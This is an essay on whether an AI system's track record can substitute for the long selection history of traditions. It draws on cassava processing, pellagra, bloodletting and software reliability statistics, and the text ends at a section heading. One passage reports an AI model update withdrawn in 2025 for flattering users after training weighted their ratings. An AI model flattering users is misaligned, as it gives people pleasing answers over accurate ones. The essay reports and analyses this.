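# Can an AI system's track record replace the long testing that traditions have had?

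## What is being compared, and can results ever stand in for understanding?

Bitter manioc, also called cassava, is a South American root crop. It is a staple for more than 500 million people, and it contains enough cyanide to poison them. Peoples of the Amazon have eaten it for thousands of years without evident harm because they prepare it by a method that takes several days, though none of them could have explained the chemistry. Anthropologists and philosophers use manioc as a standard example of a practice that people have good reason to follow even though they cannot say why it works. The example now has a practical use because AI systems answer questions, in medicine and elsewhere, that the people asking cannot check. Those who favour relying on the answers point to how well earlier ones turned out. Whether good results can justify trusting an AI system as people trust an old tradition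 depends first on what made the tradition trustworthy.

### The manioc case

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich popularized the example of manioc in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) quotes the passage at length. Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink and leave the starch and fibre to sit for two more days before baking them. All this takes about a quarter of a woman's day. The Tukanoans choose to grow the more poisonous varieties, perhaps because those yield more, as *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop* suggests.

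The steps remove the poison in different ways. Scraping takes off the peel, which in a bitter root holds about 650 parts per million of cyanide against 310 in the flesh, according to *Naturally Occurring Plant Food Toxicants and the Role of Food Processing Methods*. Grating starts a reaction that Nzwalo and Cliff (2011) describe in *Konzo*, their review of the paralytic disease of that name. The root stores linamarin inside its cells, and an enzyme that breaks it down sits in the cell walls. Tearing the tissue brings the two together. The product, acetone cyanohydrin, then breaks down into acetone and hydrogen cyanide, which escapes as a gas. Boiling a whole root works badly because heat disables the enzyme before it can finish breaking down the linamarin. *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides* reports that boiling, steaming, baking or frying fresh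 roots leaves half or more of the cyanide.

A method of processing cassava can remove 90% of the cyanide and still be dangerous. Fresh bitter cassava roots often contain 100 to 500 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram, and traditional fermentation removes over 90% of it, according to *Tropical Plantains, Tubers, and Roots*, a 2026 review. The international limit for cassava flour is 10 milligrams per kilogram. A root at the top of the range would have to lose 98% of its cyanide to meet that limit, and even more if it is then dried, because drying concentrates whatever remains.

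Henrich's argument depends on what the eater can notice. Boiling manioc removes the bitter taste and prevents the vomiting and diarrhoea of acute poisoning. A mother who boiled it but skipped the more tedious steps would find that the food tasted fine and nobody fell ill, and she would have hours more for her children. On Henrich's account, goitre and nerve damage would follow years or decades later, when nobody would think to blame the recipe. She couldn't learn from her neighbours either, because they all process their manioc properly and she has probably never met a case of chronic poisoning.

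Not all the harm from manioc takes years or decades to appear. In konzo, after several weeks of badly processed manioc and too little protein, a person's legs stiffen and weaken, usually in less than a week, and they do not recover. Even with so short a delay, people mostly missed the cause. People in the Congo blamed sorcery or divine punishment. Health workers in Mozambique in 1981 first suspected a virus, and some cases in the Democratic Republic of Congo were mistaken for polio. Diet makes the cause even harder to identify. *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis* (2021) gives nutrition a prominent role, so two families might eat the same flour and only one of them suffer. Some of the damage has no outward sign. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* (2024) describes impaired cognition in children from konzo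 regions who never had konzo.

The Portuguese took manioc to West Africa at the start of the seventeenth century without the methods for processing it, which makes its history there a rough test of all this. The plant spread fast because it grows on poor soil and survives drought. Henrich writes that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious health problem in Africa hundreds of years later, and that the effective processing methods some groups have developed are spreading slowly. Published papers had reported 6,788 cases of konzo by 2009. Nzwalo and Cliff think this is far too low and cite an unofficial figure of 100,000 for the Democratic Republic of Congo alone in 2000.

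Many of the African communities with konzo, though, knew a method that worked but cut it short. Banea, Poulter and Rosling, in *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, found that women in the affected Bandundu region soaked their roots for only one night when they were in a hurry to sell, while women in a neighbouring unaffected region always soaked theirs for four. In Kahemba, a zone of the same province, konzo reportedly reaches 20% of the people in some villages, according to *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment*. During drought, the plant makes more of the toxin, sometimes more than the customary processing can remove, so people who follow the custom exactly can still end up paralysed.

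The Tukanoans also probably don't act on blind faith. Mercier and Morin point out in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* that the hard early steps have benefits anyone can notice. Only the two-day rest looks pointless, and it takes patience rather than work. When they asked Darna Dufour, who did most of the primary research, whether the rest made any difference to the bread, she said it gave a sourer taste and a better texture, which people there preferred. (Mercier and Morin concede that the Tukanoans may have come to like the taste because they grew up with it, and propose a tasting with people from other cultures.) The Conversation's *Cassava* describes growers in the Peruvian Amazon who breed their plants with toxicity in mind, so at least some people in the region know the root is poisonous. A narrower version of Henrich's point remains. A cook who rests the mixture for the flavour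 still cannot taste whether the last of the cyanide has gone, so she depends on a match between flavour and safety that she cannot test.

### An answer nobody can check

Suppose a woman of forty asks an AI system whether to start a drug that she would take for thirty years. The system recommends it and gives plausible reasons, but neither she nor her doctor can tell whether those reasons are sound, or whether they had anything to do with how the system reached its recommendation. If the advice is bad, she may not find out until she is sixty, or ever, since people of that age fall ill for many reasons. She is in much the same position as the Tukanoan cook, except that no earlier generation has followed this advice. Instead, she has a claim about results, that the system has given a great many earlier answers with few known disasters.

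A few terms help keep the two cases apart. An *opaque answer* is one whose grounds the people relying on it cannot check or follow, so an answer that is opaque to a patient can be clear to a pharmacologist. A *selection history* is the generations over which a practice spread, persisted or vanished partly because of what happened to the people who followed it. A *track record* is the observed outcomes, both successes and failures, of acting on a system's answers. *Latency* is the time between following advice and its harm appearing, which is four to six hours for acute cyanide poisoning, weeks for konzo, and perhaps decades for the drug.

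Engineers who study reliability use the word *demand* for one occasion on which a system has to perform, such as one question put to an adviser. A run of demands with no observed failure is a *failure-free record*. Such a record can include unnoticed failures, so a family that only boils its bitter manioc may have one for years. A *version* is one fixed state of an AI system, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), instructions, settings and tools. Any track record belongs to the version or versions that produced it.

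### The substitution argument

The case for letting a track record do the work of a tradition has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A person may follow a practice she does not understand if its history is good enough evidence that following it turns out well.
2. A track record of good outcomes is a history of that kind.
3. So a good enough track record entitles her to follow an AI system's opaque answers.

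The second premise is the more obvious one to challenge, since many generations of people whose survival depended on a practice may provide a different kind of evidence from a few years of satisfied users. But the first premise also needs defending. If it is false, the tradition was never trustworthy in the relevant way, and the track record has nothing to replace.

The usual defence of tradition starts from how badly individuals learn when feedback is slow. People easily learn to avoid nettles, but it took a long time to demonstrate what smoking does to health, as Levy (2022) recalls in *Bad Beliefs*. He argues that when an action's effect is distant and only probable, a custom shaped over many generations can do better than a clever person with one lifetime of observations. Changing the custom may then make things worse. Members of the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia tried to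 make their own cakes from the seeds of the nardoo plant, not knowing that the local people roasted the seeds before grinding them to remove toxins. One man survived, after accepting more help from the Yandruwandha.

Indigenous Americans cooked maize with wood ash, lime or ground shells, and when ethnographers asked why, they often answered only that it was their custom. The alkali releases niacin, a vitamin the body cannot otherwise get from the grain. Europeans adopted maize without this treatment and got pellagra, which begins as a skin disease and can end in dementia and death. According to Slate Star Codex, the United States had three million cases of vitamin deficiency and up to 100,000 deaths. Henrich, quoted in Nautilus' *The Secret of Our Evolutionary Success Is Faith*, says that the people skilled in such practices often "do not understand how or why they work".

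So deferring to a custom sometimes has enormous benefits, but these examples don't show how often. Writers choose them because chemists later vindicated the customs, and a fair count would also have to include customs that weren't vindicated.

### Results before mechanisms

Medicine offers a more balanced test, because doctors have had to deal with both treatments that work for unknown reasons and theories that sound right but fail. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London drew on this experience to argue against requiring medical AI to be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works. London borrows Aristotle's point that an empiric, someone with long experience but no theory, often gets better results than someone with only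 theory.

Plausible theories have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning. A series of clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Oncologists gave women with late-stage breast cancer high-dose chemotherapy and bone-marrow transplants based on another plausible theory that also proved false. In a trial among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were more likely to develop cancer and to die than those who did not. London concludes that where causal knowledge is patchy, testing results should come before explaining them. He calls it "a lethal prejudice" to insist on simpler models across the board when they are less accurate.

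That argument strongly supports the first premise but does very little to support the second. London wants careful testing, with prospective trials that compare the AI system with existing care before any hospital adopts it. He would restrict each system to the tasks on which someone has validated it, and keep auditing it afterwards. A track record from ordinary use has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the woman who took the drug on an AI system's advice and stayed well would have stayed well without the drug.

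Lithium is also a fairly favorable example for trusting results without understanding. Its useful dose is close to the toxic one, so doctors measure its level in the patient's blood and can monitor treatment even though they don't know how the drug works. Lithium is the same element in every tablet, every year, whereas an AI product can change while keeping its name.

A more general theory comes from the philosopher Juan Durán and his colleagues, under the name *computational reliabilism*. Its parent is reliabilism, the view that a person has good grounds for a belief if it comes from a process that mostly yields true ones. Durán and Nico Formanek applied this to computer simulations in 2018, and Durán and Karin Jongsma carried it over to medical AI in 2021. Nobody can follow every step of a very large computation, they reason, so following the steps cannot be what entitles anyone to believe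 the output. The reliability of the process can. They list four kinds of evidence for it:

- verification and validation, meaning checks that the program computes what its makers intended and that the output fits the world;
- robustness analysis, meaning checks that the result holds up when the model or its assumptions vary;
- the history of earlier successes and failures with the method;
- the expert knowledge that went into building and judging it.

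A track record is the third item, so even under the theory most favorable to opaque answers, it is one kind of evidence among several. Durán and Jongsma add that good grounds for believing a result do not by themselves justify a doctor in acting on it.

Reliabilism also has the old problem of how to describe the process whose reliability counts. Suppose an AI system correctly answers 99% of the medical questions people ask it, but only half of those about rare drug interactions. A patient with a rare drug interaction needs to know the accuracy for those questions, but the overall accuracy is easiest for a company to measure.

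### When a method stops working

Critics of London and Durán answer that an explanation, unlike any run of results, lets people see in advance where a method will fail. A village might dry its manioc roots the same way for thirty good years, and all thirty would count in the method's favour just before a drought made it fail. Anyone who knew that drought raises the toxin in the plant would have had reason to worry in time.

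Worse, a run of good results can discourage people from taking precautions. Researchers introduced three Mozambican villages that had previously suffered konzo to the wetting method, a safer way to treat cassava flour. Between 30 and 40% of households adopted it in two of the villages, and fewer in the third, compared with 68 to 94% in the Democratic Republic of Congo. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* attributes the gap to the weather, explaining that few or no new cases appeared in Mozambique in years of normal rain, so the women had little incentive to use the method.

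London himself discusses an AI case. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that an accurate model for predicting death from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as safer than average. These patients died less often in the data because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could go home would have denied them the care that had kept them alive. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and correct it.

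London replies that the model correctly predicted who dies under standard care, which was the question its data could answer. Nobody had validated it for the separate question of who needs care. He is correct, but a hospital can apply his rule only if it knows that asthmatics have good survival figures because they receive intensive care. That knowledge is a kind of explanation, but it is about the hospital and doesn't require seeing inside the model. The critics are right that someone must understand the conditions behind a good record, but they go too far if they infer that this requires understanding how the model works.

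Explanations also have to be true to be useful in unfamiliar cases. Pregnant women in Fiji avoid shark and some other seafood, which does protect their babies from toxins, but one reason people give is that the baby might otherwise be born with rough skin like a shark's. A woman who extended the custom on that reasoning would avoid all rough-skinned fish and eat smooth toxic ones. Surgeons who performed radical mastectomies made the same mistake of relying on a false explanation. London adds that people readily give reasons for their decisions after the fact, and that these may not reveal why they decided as they did, so requiring plausible reasons from a machine provides less assurance than it seems to.

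Two other objections concern doctors more than machines. One is that a doctor who cannot tell a patient why she recommends a treatment gives worse care, even if the treatment is right. On this view, she should use a black box only when the patient's situation is desperate, or when she can confirm the output herself, as a writer does with a spellchecker. The other objection uses London's own phrase to argue against him that an accurate model that doctors misread or ignore may do patients less good than a weaker one they understand. This is a reason to measure patients' health rather than the model's accuracy, and London could accept it without giving up much. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025 and found the case against autonomous black-box algorithms compelling, but did not extend that verdict to all medical AI that lacks explanations.

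A weaker form of the first premise still holds. A good track record supports following an opaque practice as long as circumstances resemble those in which the record built up and someone can notice when they no longer do. Tukanoan cooks could meet the first condition without thinking about it if their roots, rivers and recipe changed slowly, but people who rely on AI systems will have to check whether they meet it.

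### Answers that need no record

The substitution argument matters only for answers that people cannot check directly. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language and have a small program test every step against the rules of logic. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter whether it came from a professor or an AI system with a poor track record. The reader still has to trust the checking program and confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but both are much easier than finding the proof. Computer code is harder to check conclusively, because tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of. People can't check a forecast of tomorrow's rain today, but they can by tomorrow night, so a forecaster's record builds up quickly and is hard to fake.

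Whether an answer can be checked directly depends partly on the instruments available. A Tukanoan cook can judge the safety of her bread only by her family's health. A chemist can measure the cyanide in it and compare the result with the limit of 10 milligrams per kilogram, without asking how many generations have eaten bread made this way. As tests improve, some AI advice will become checkable in the same way, and where a cheap and accurate test exists, it is better than any record. The hard cases are those like the thirty-year drug, where the only test is to take the advice and see what happens.

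## What does a long selection history show, and does training give an AI one?

When the only way to test advice is to follow it and wait, as with the thirty-year drug, an old tradition seems to have a large advantage because its followers have already waited. But nobody recorded how they fared. The case for trusting the tradition anyway relies on a theory that people's deaths and successes affect which customs the next generation follows. How much a custom's age counts in its favor depends on how fast this process works and which harms it removes.

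### Improvement without understanding

Suppose the families of a fishing valley salt their catch for different lengths of time, depending on what they were taught, how much salt they have, and what taste they prefer. None of them has heard of bacteria, but the families that salt too briefly fall ill more often. A young woman starting a household copies the long salting of a family that seems to be thriving, and probably its prayers to the river too, since she can't tell which keeps the family healthy.

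Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) describe several rules of thumb people use to choose whom to copy, such as favoring the successful, the prestigious or the majority. They also point out that customs can improve faster than genes, because people experiment with some purpose while genetic mutations arise regardless of what would be useful. Over a few generations, long salting could spread through the valley without anyone working out what salt does.

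Whole groups can also rise and fall with their customs. A village whose customs keep poisoning its people has fewer children, loses fights with its neighbours, or loses young people who move away. This selects between customs only if villages stay different from one another even as people move between them. Richerson and colleagues argue that conformity keeps them different, because newcomers take up the habits of the village they join and the villagers punish those who don't. Conformity also keeps a harmful custom going once most of the village follows it.

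In a study published in 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested the copying part of this process in the laboratory. They gave French university students a wheel with a sliding weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to get it down a sloping one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel's time depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where its centre of mass is at the start. The students were split into 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, then passed the settings and results of the last two to the next person in the chain. Everyone but the last person was paid partly according to how well the next person did, which gave them a reason to help.

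The wheels got much faster. First-generation students' wheels averaged 123.6 metres an hour on the last try, and fifth-generation students' wheels averaged 145.7. The fastest possible wheel would reach about 154. The students' understanding did not improve. When the researchers showed them ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster, the first generation got 4.60 right on average and the fifth got 4.47.

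In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory of the wheel for the next person. The wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors that matter. Another 32 got a theory about one factor, and they tended to build only the kind of wheel that followed from it. They understood that factor better than students with no theory, but understood the other factor worse.

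Other researchers dispute the finding about understanding. A second team rebuilt the device with a steel axle, wrote a longer test, and added a control group who never handled the wheel. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that understanding rose along with speed in that team's chains. The anthropologist Olivier Morin objected, in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, that even the original students did not tinker at random. They avoided settings that would have made the wheel worse in both respects. Robert Boyd, one of Derex's co-authors, still thinks the evidence on balance favours accumulated copying over individual cleverness.

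Whoever is right, the students saw their results quickly, which the Tukanoan cook does not. At these speeds, a wheel takes less than half a minute to reach the bottom, and its time was the only result that counted. If the fastest settings had also cracked the axle after a thousand runs, the chains of students would still have settled on them. The experiment is good evidence that people can improve a result they can see without knowing what produces it. If a harm takes decades to appear and nobody connects it with its cause, copying successful people does much less to remove the harmful custom. Its removal then depends mostly on a slower process, in which the families and groups that follow the custom dwindle.

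### How many centuries it takes

The best-known estimate of how long that takes comes from the highlands of New Guinea. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used ethnographers' records of warfare there to calculate how often clans disappeared. Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, gives their results as between 1.6 and 31.3% of clans in each 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7%. (*Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* gives 10% for the same study.) Soltis and his colleagues calculated that, at such rates, a custom that helped its group would need 500 to 1,000 years, or 20 to 40 generations, to spread to most of the groups in a region.

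When a clan lost a war and disappeared, most of its members survived and scattered to relatives in other clans, where they took up new customs. This makes selection on culture possible where selection on genes would fail, but it also means that the clans competed mainly at war. Richerson and colleagues admit that the New Guinea records contain little evidence about which customs won. They offer the Nuer of southern Sudan as a clearer case. Nuer customs about bridewealth, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's, held together larger tribes than those of the neighbouring Dinka, so the Nuer could field larger forces. They expanded rapidly into Dinka territory in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and absorbed many Dinka. Presumably the absorbed Dinka also learned to cook and treat illness as the Nuer did, whether or not the Nuer way was healthier.

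A custom that a whole people shares may face much less competition than a clan does. Turchin notes that New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which could not have survived if whole peoples often wiped one another out. Clans die out and new ones form, but mostly within the same people, and he concludes that selection between peoples there is very weak. Speakers of a language often share their methods of preparing a staple food, so the rate for clans may greatly overstate how severely those methods have been tested.

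Some scholars doubt that selection between groups explains much. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, agrees that groups with different cultures compete, but finds that people often judge and reshape their norms to suit their own interests. In the theory, people instead adopt and enforce whatever norms they find. The philosopher Kim Sterelny objects that people learn a skill from many others and from their own attempts, so a custom has no clear parent to inherit from. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* summarises his case.

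These doubts weaken the case for trusting a custom because of its age. If people keep and change customs by judging the results, customs will be good in the ways people can judge. Their age would be very little evidence against harms that nobody noticed, which are the harms a long history was supposed to be most useful for ruling out.

### Large harms and small ones

Suppose selection does work, and a practice reduces its followers' growth by a share *s* in each generation, compared with people who do something else. After *g* generations, the ratio of followers to non-followers has fallen to (1 − *s*)^*g* of its starting value. In the table, half of the people follow the practice at the start, and a generation is 25 years.

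| Harm per generation (*s*) | Odds after 20 generations (500 years) | Share of people still following it | Time for the odds to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 49.5% | about 17,000 years |
| 1% | 0.82 | 45% | about 1,700 years |
| 5% | 0.36 | 26% | about 340 years |
| 10% | 0.12 | 11% | about 165 years |

A stranger who arrives after 500 years and copies someone at random has an 11% chance of picking up the practice with the 10% harm. Selection has barely reduced her chance of picking up the practice with the 1% harm, from 50% at the start to 45%. Yet a 1% harm could mean that the practice kills one follower in a hundred before they have children, a death rate no regulator would accept for a headache pill.

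The formula makes the case for tradition look stronger than it is because it leaves out luck. In a real valley with a dozen villages, a flood or a war can wipe out the people with the better practice, and when *s* is small, such accidents matter more than the practice does.

It also reflects only harm that reduces growth. A practice that kills people at seventy, after their children have grown up and learned it, has an *s* close to zero. So does one that leaves people in pain for forty years without reducing the number of children they raise. Grandparents help feed and teach the young, so their deaths affect growth somewhat, but anyone deciding whether to follow the practice would give their suffering far more weight than that.

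A practice can spread through copying even if it causes early deaths among its followers. Suppose these deaths reduce the followers' growth by 5% in each generation, but the practice attracts 6% more converts than the alternative, perhaps because a prestigious family follows it. The ratio of followers to non-followers is multiplied by 0.95 × 1.06, or 1.007, in every generation, so the practice slowly spreads. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* compares this kind of spread to that of a virus, because it can happen regardless of the well-being of the people who carry the trait.

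A long selection history is therefore evidence that a practice let enough of its followers survive, and that enough people copied it, in the places and conditions where they lived. A practice can do this without resting on any true belief or making anyone happier. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of irrational intelligence*, an essay in praise of tradition, Trask recalls studies that found parents to be less happy than people without children. Trask replies that the traditional advice was always to have children, and that the people who followed it are the reason anyone is here to do the studies. That is true, but it would be true whether or not children had made those people happy. A tradition of childlessness tends to disappear even if all its followers are happy.

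### Three old practices that did harm

Bloodletting shows that a practice's age alone is not good evidence that it works. Doctors bled their patients from the time of the ancient Greeks until well into the nineteenth century, but today they use it for only a few conditions, such as an inherited overload of iron. Some made-up but reasonable numbers show how the practice could last. Suppose that one person in twenty was bled for a serious illness before they had finished having children, and that the bleeding killed an extra one in twenty of those. Then *s* is 0.25%, and after 80 generations, or 2,000 years, the odds of finding a believer in bloodletting would have fallen only to 0.82 of what they were. Most of Europe also bled its sick, so people had few healthier neighbours to copy.

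Counting outcomes was much quicker. In Paris in the 1830s, the physician Pierre Louis compared 77 patients with pneumonia according to when their doctors had first bled them. Of those bled in the first four days, 44% died, against 25% of those bled later. The groups were small and nobody had assigned patients to them at random, so this was weak evidence by modern standards. Still, it gave reason to doubt bloodletting, when a hundred generations of patients had not settled whether it worked.

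Herbalists in Europe and Asia have used plants of the genus *Aristolochia* since antiquity, often for women in childbirth. The plants contain acids that scar the kidneys and cause urinary tract cancer. The danger became widely known only in the early 1990s, when doctors in Belgium noticed that young women with failing kidneys had been to the same slimming clinic. The clinic's pills contained an *Aristolochia* species that a supplier had substituted for another herb, and about a hundred women fell ill. When surgeons later removed the kidneys and ureters of 39 patients to prevent cancer, 18 already had it.

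Doctors could identify the cause only because a cluster of young patients had attended a single clinic and had good medical records. A village herbalist would have seen one customer's kidneys fail years after treatment, and another's not fail at all. The Belgian women took the herb daily for months, and the old remedies may have used less of it. That could explain why the women's kidneys failed so fast, but it doesn't show that the traditional use was safe. In Taiwan, where people took *Aristolochia* as ordinary herbal medicine, researchers have found chemical traces of its acids in the kidneys of patients with these cancers. Most such patients are past the age of having children, so their deaths would hardly have slowed the spread of the remedy.

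Maize caused harm in a different way, because the tradition in the Americas was sound. Only maize cooked with ash or lime had a selection history, but Europeans ate the grain untreated, trusting it because it had fed whole civilizations. The Spanish physician Gaspar Casal described the resulting disease, pellagra, among the poor of Asturias in 1735, and it was still killing people in the American South in the early twentieth century.

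In the nearly two centuries between, or seven to eight generations, people who ate untreated maize neither died out nor discovered lime treatment. The table suggests why. Even a harm of 10% takes six or seven generations to halve the odds, and *s* measures harm relative to the alternative, which for many of these people was going hungry. Incomplete processing of manioc has lasted in parts of Africa for similar reasons. A selection history applies to the whole practice in its original setting, and people who adopt only part of that practice may need many centuries to build up a new history.

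### Has AI already had its generations?

The comparison so far has assumed that AI systems come without a selection history. Two writers give reasons to think otherwise. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's reason is that language models learn from what earlier generations wrote. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, a talk to a workshop on AI and culture, Shalizi (2026) argues that generative AI retrieves information and recombines it according to formulas. He adds that much of human culture is formulaic too and that formulas are traditions, and concludes that generative AI is tradition in mechanical form. He quotes the historian Jacques Barzun, who separated intelligence, which dies with its owner, from intellect, a common stock that people hand down and can use without proving everything again.

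This describes many chatbot answers well. A person who asks a chatbot how to cook dried maize, and is told to use lime, receives an old practice and whatever evidence its history provides. But that evidence supports the practice, not the chatbot. She could have found the same method in a cookbook. The chatbot's contribution was to pass it on complete, which the Europeans failed to do.

The inheritance is also mixed. A library contains what people wrote down and copied, which for most of history included instructions for bleeding the sick. An answer that combines parts of several traditions is a new practice, as porridge made from untreated maize once was. The woman asking about the thirty-year drug cannot inherit much, because no earlier generation has taken it.

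The other reason concerns the training itself, which Trask compares to the growth of a tradition. A neural network begins with more or less random weights and makes guesses, and the training program adjusts the weights when the guesses are bad. After trillions of rounds the network is capable, though nobody reasoned out what the weights should be. "A belief stays in the weights exactly as long as it lowers the loss," Trask writes. The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. His example is a move that the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match against one of the world's best Go players. Commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won.

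Training is a selection process in the broad sense, and it produces skill that nobody can explain. The important part is how it scores the results. In Go, the score is what people care about, because a move is good only if it helps to win, and the game ends within hours. AlphaGo's training could therefore take in the full consequences of every move. It resembled the wheel experiment, but with far more tries.

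A language model spends most of its training predicting the next piece of a text, and its score depends on whether the prediction matches what the writer wrote. Suppose a model were trained only on the medical books of 1750. When a patient in those books has a fever, the doctor soon bleeds him, so training would reward the model for predicting the bleeding. If the patient died three pages later, the model would learn to predict the death too, but the death would not lower its score for predicting the bleeding.

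Modern models also learn from modern books, which include Louis's figures and the reports from Belgium. They can therefore learn the consequences of a practice second-hand, if people tried it, noticed what happened and wrote it down. This is a real advantage over the village herbalist, but it comes from the people who did the counting. Their records cover people who followed other advice in the past and cannot include what happens to those who follow the model's own new answers.

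Later stages of training come closer to that. Developers have people compare answers, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. A rater usually judges an answer within minutes, by how sound and helpful it looks, so advice that will damage someone's kidneys in fifteen years can get the same mark as advice that won't. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users, after a training change that gave weight to their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The prestigious family's harmful custom spread in much the same way, because people liked it.

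For some tasks, developers can score the consequences themselves. They run the code a model writes and reward the model if the code passes its tests, or they check a mathematical answer against the right one. Training on these tasks does select for answers that work, at least as far as the tests can detect. But users could check most of these answers too, so they have less need of a selection history.

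Trask's essay contains the best argument against giving training the authority of tradition. He says that a scientific study tests a narrow claim against a small slice of life, and so can mislead, while famine, plague, war and the raising of children all test a tradition at once. He groups AI with tradition, but by his own standard most of it belongs with the scientific study, because a score for predicting text or pleasing a rater covers a very narrow slice of life. Trillions of rounds of training make the model better at what the score measures but add no information about a harm that the score leaves out.

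Competition between companies would weed out a system whose advice ruined many customers' lives, because the company would lose those customers, but it would do little to weed out one that rarely caused harm. If a system's answers killed one customer in ten thousand every year, the company would lose 0.01% of its customers a year to those deaths, and it would replace the model long before such a small loss made a difference. The deaths would hurt its business only if people found out and left, or sued.

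Traditions' one real strength against slow and hidden dangers is that harmful practices can die out without anyone identifying the harm, though this works only on large harms and takes centuries. The people who pass on a recipe also eat the food, so a recipe that kills young cooks has fewer cooks to pass it on, even if nobody suspects it. A user's death doesn't change an AI model's weights unless someone connects it to the model's answer and the company acts.

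## How much confidence does a run of good outcomes justify?

If a user's death does not by itself correct an AI model, somebody has to count how often the model's answers turn out badly. Suppose they count perfectly, the system never changes, every failure shows up at once and someone reports it, and the demands are independent, so a failure on one doesn't affect the chance of a failure on the next. Real AI systems break all of these conditions, since some harms take years to appear, users don't report everything, and companies change their models. But even under ideal conditions, a track record justifies less confidence than people might expect.

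### The rule of three

A system that fails on average once in 1,000 requests has a 0.999 chance of succeeding on each one. Its chance of handling 3,000 requests without a failure is 0.999^3000, or about 5%, and a less reliable system has a smaller chance. So if a system has handled 3,000 requests without a failure, either it fails less than once in 1,000 requests or it has had luck that comes at most one time in twenty. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

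The same reasoning works for a record of any length. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the *rule of three*. Supporting a failure rate ten times lower therefore takes a record ten times as long. For example, 300 clean answers support a failure rate below 1 in 100, and 30,000 support one below 1 in 10,000.

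An assessor can still show a low failure rate after a bad answer, but needs a longer record. With one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two it becomes about 6.3. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the assessor would need about 4,700 demands with one failure, instead of 3,000 with none.

Having 95% confidence that a system meets a reliability target doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that it does. Imagine 1,000 medical chatbots, of which 990 fail on average once in 1,000 questions and ten never fail. Each answers 3,000 questions. About 49 of the unreliable ones answer all of them without failing, as do all ten reliable ones. A hospital that picks at random from the chatbots with perfect records has a 49 in 59 chance, or 83%, of picking an unreliable one.

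### Even odds

To work out how likely a system is to be reliable, an assessor has to start with a view of how likely each failure rate was before the test. Bayesian statisticians call this view a *prior*. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

The average of (1 − *p*)^*n* over all these rates is 1/(*n* + 1), so that is the chance of *n* clean demands before any testing. The chance of 2*n* clean demands is 1/(2*n* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that *n* clean demands are followed by *n* more:

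(*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1)

After any long run of good answers, the chance that an equally long run will follow is almost exactly one half. After 3,000 good answers in a row, for example, the next 3,000 have an even chance of all being good. The chance that the next 30,000 will all be good is only 9%.

This result is consistent with the rule of three, though it sounds much more pessimistic. With a uniform prior, the probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 answers without a failure is also 95%. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 3,000 is well below that limit, but it still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in the next 3,000 answers.

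In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini applied a version of this result to software that runs continuously. If an assessor starts with no useful knowledge, a program that has run for some number of hours without failing has an even chance of running for that many again. To have an even chance of lasting a billion more hours, it must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

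Littlewood and Strigini chose a billion hours because civil aviation rules call for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, so each can account for only a small part of that risk. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that operation alone cannot establish reliability this high in advance. Two NASA researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, reached the same conclusion in the same year.

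Finding and fixing faults doesn't get around the problem, because testing finds the frequent faults first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini report that, in tests of a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program with 1,000 such faults would fail every five years on average, and removing any one of them would make no visible difference.

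Software can still be very reliable. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by using many of them for a long time, and finding out that way is riskier for an airline than for a telephone company.

### 275 million miles

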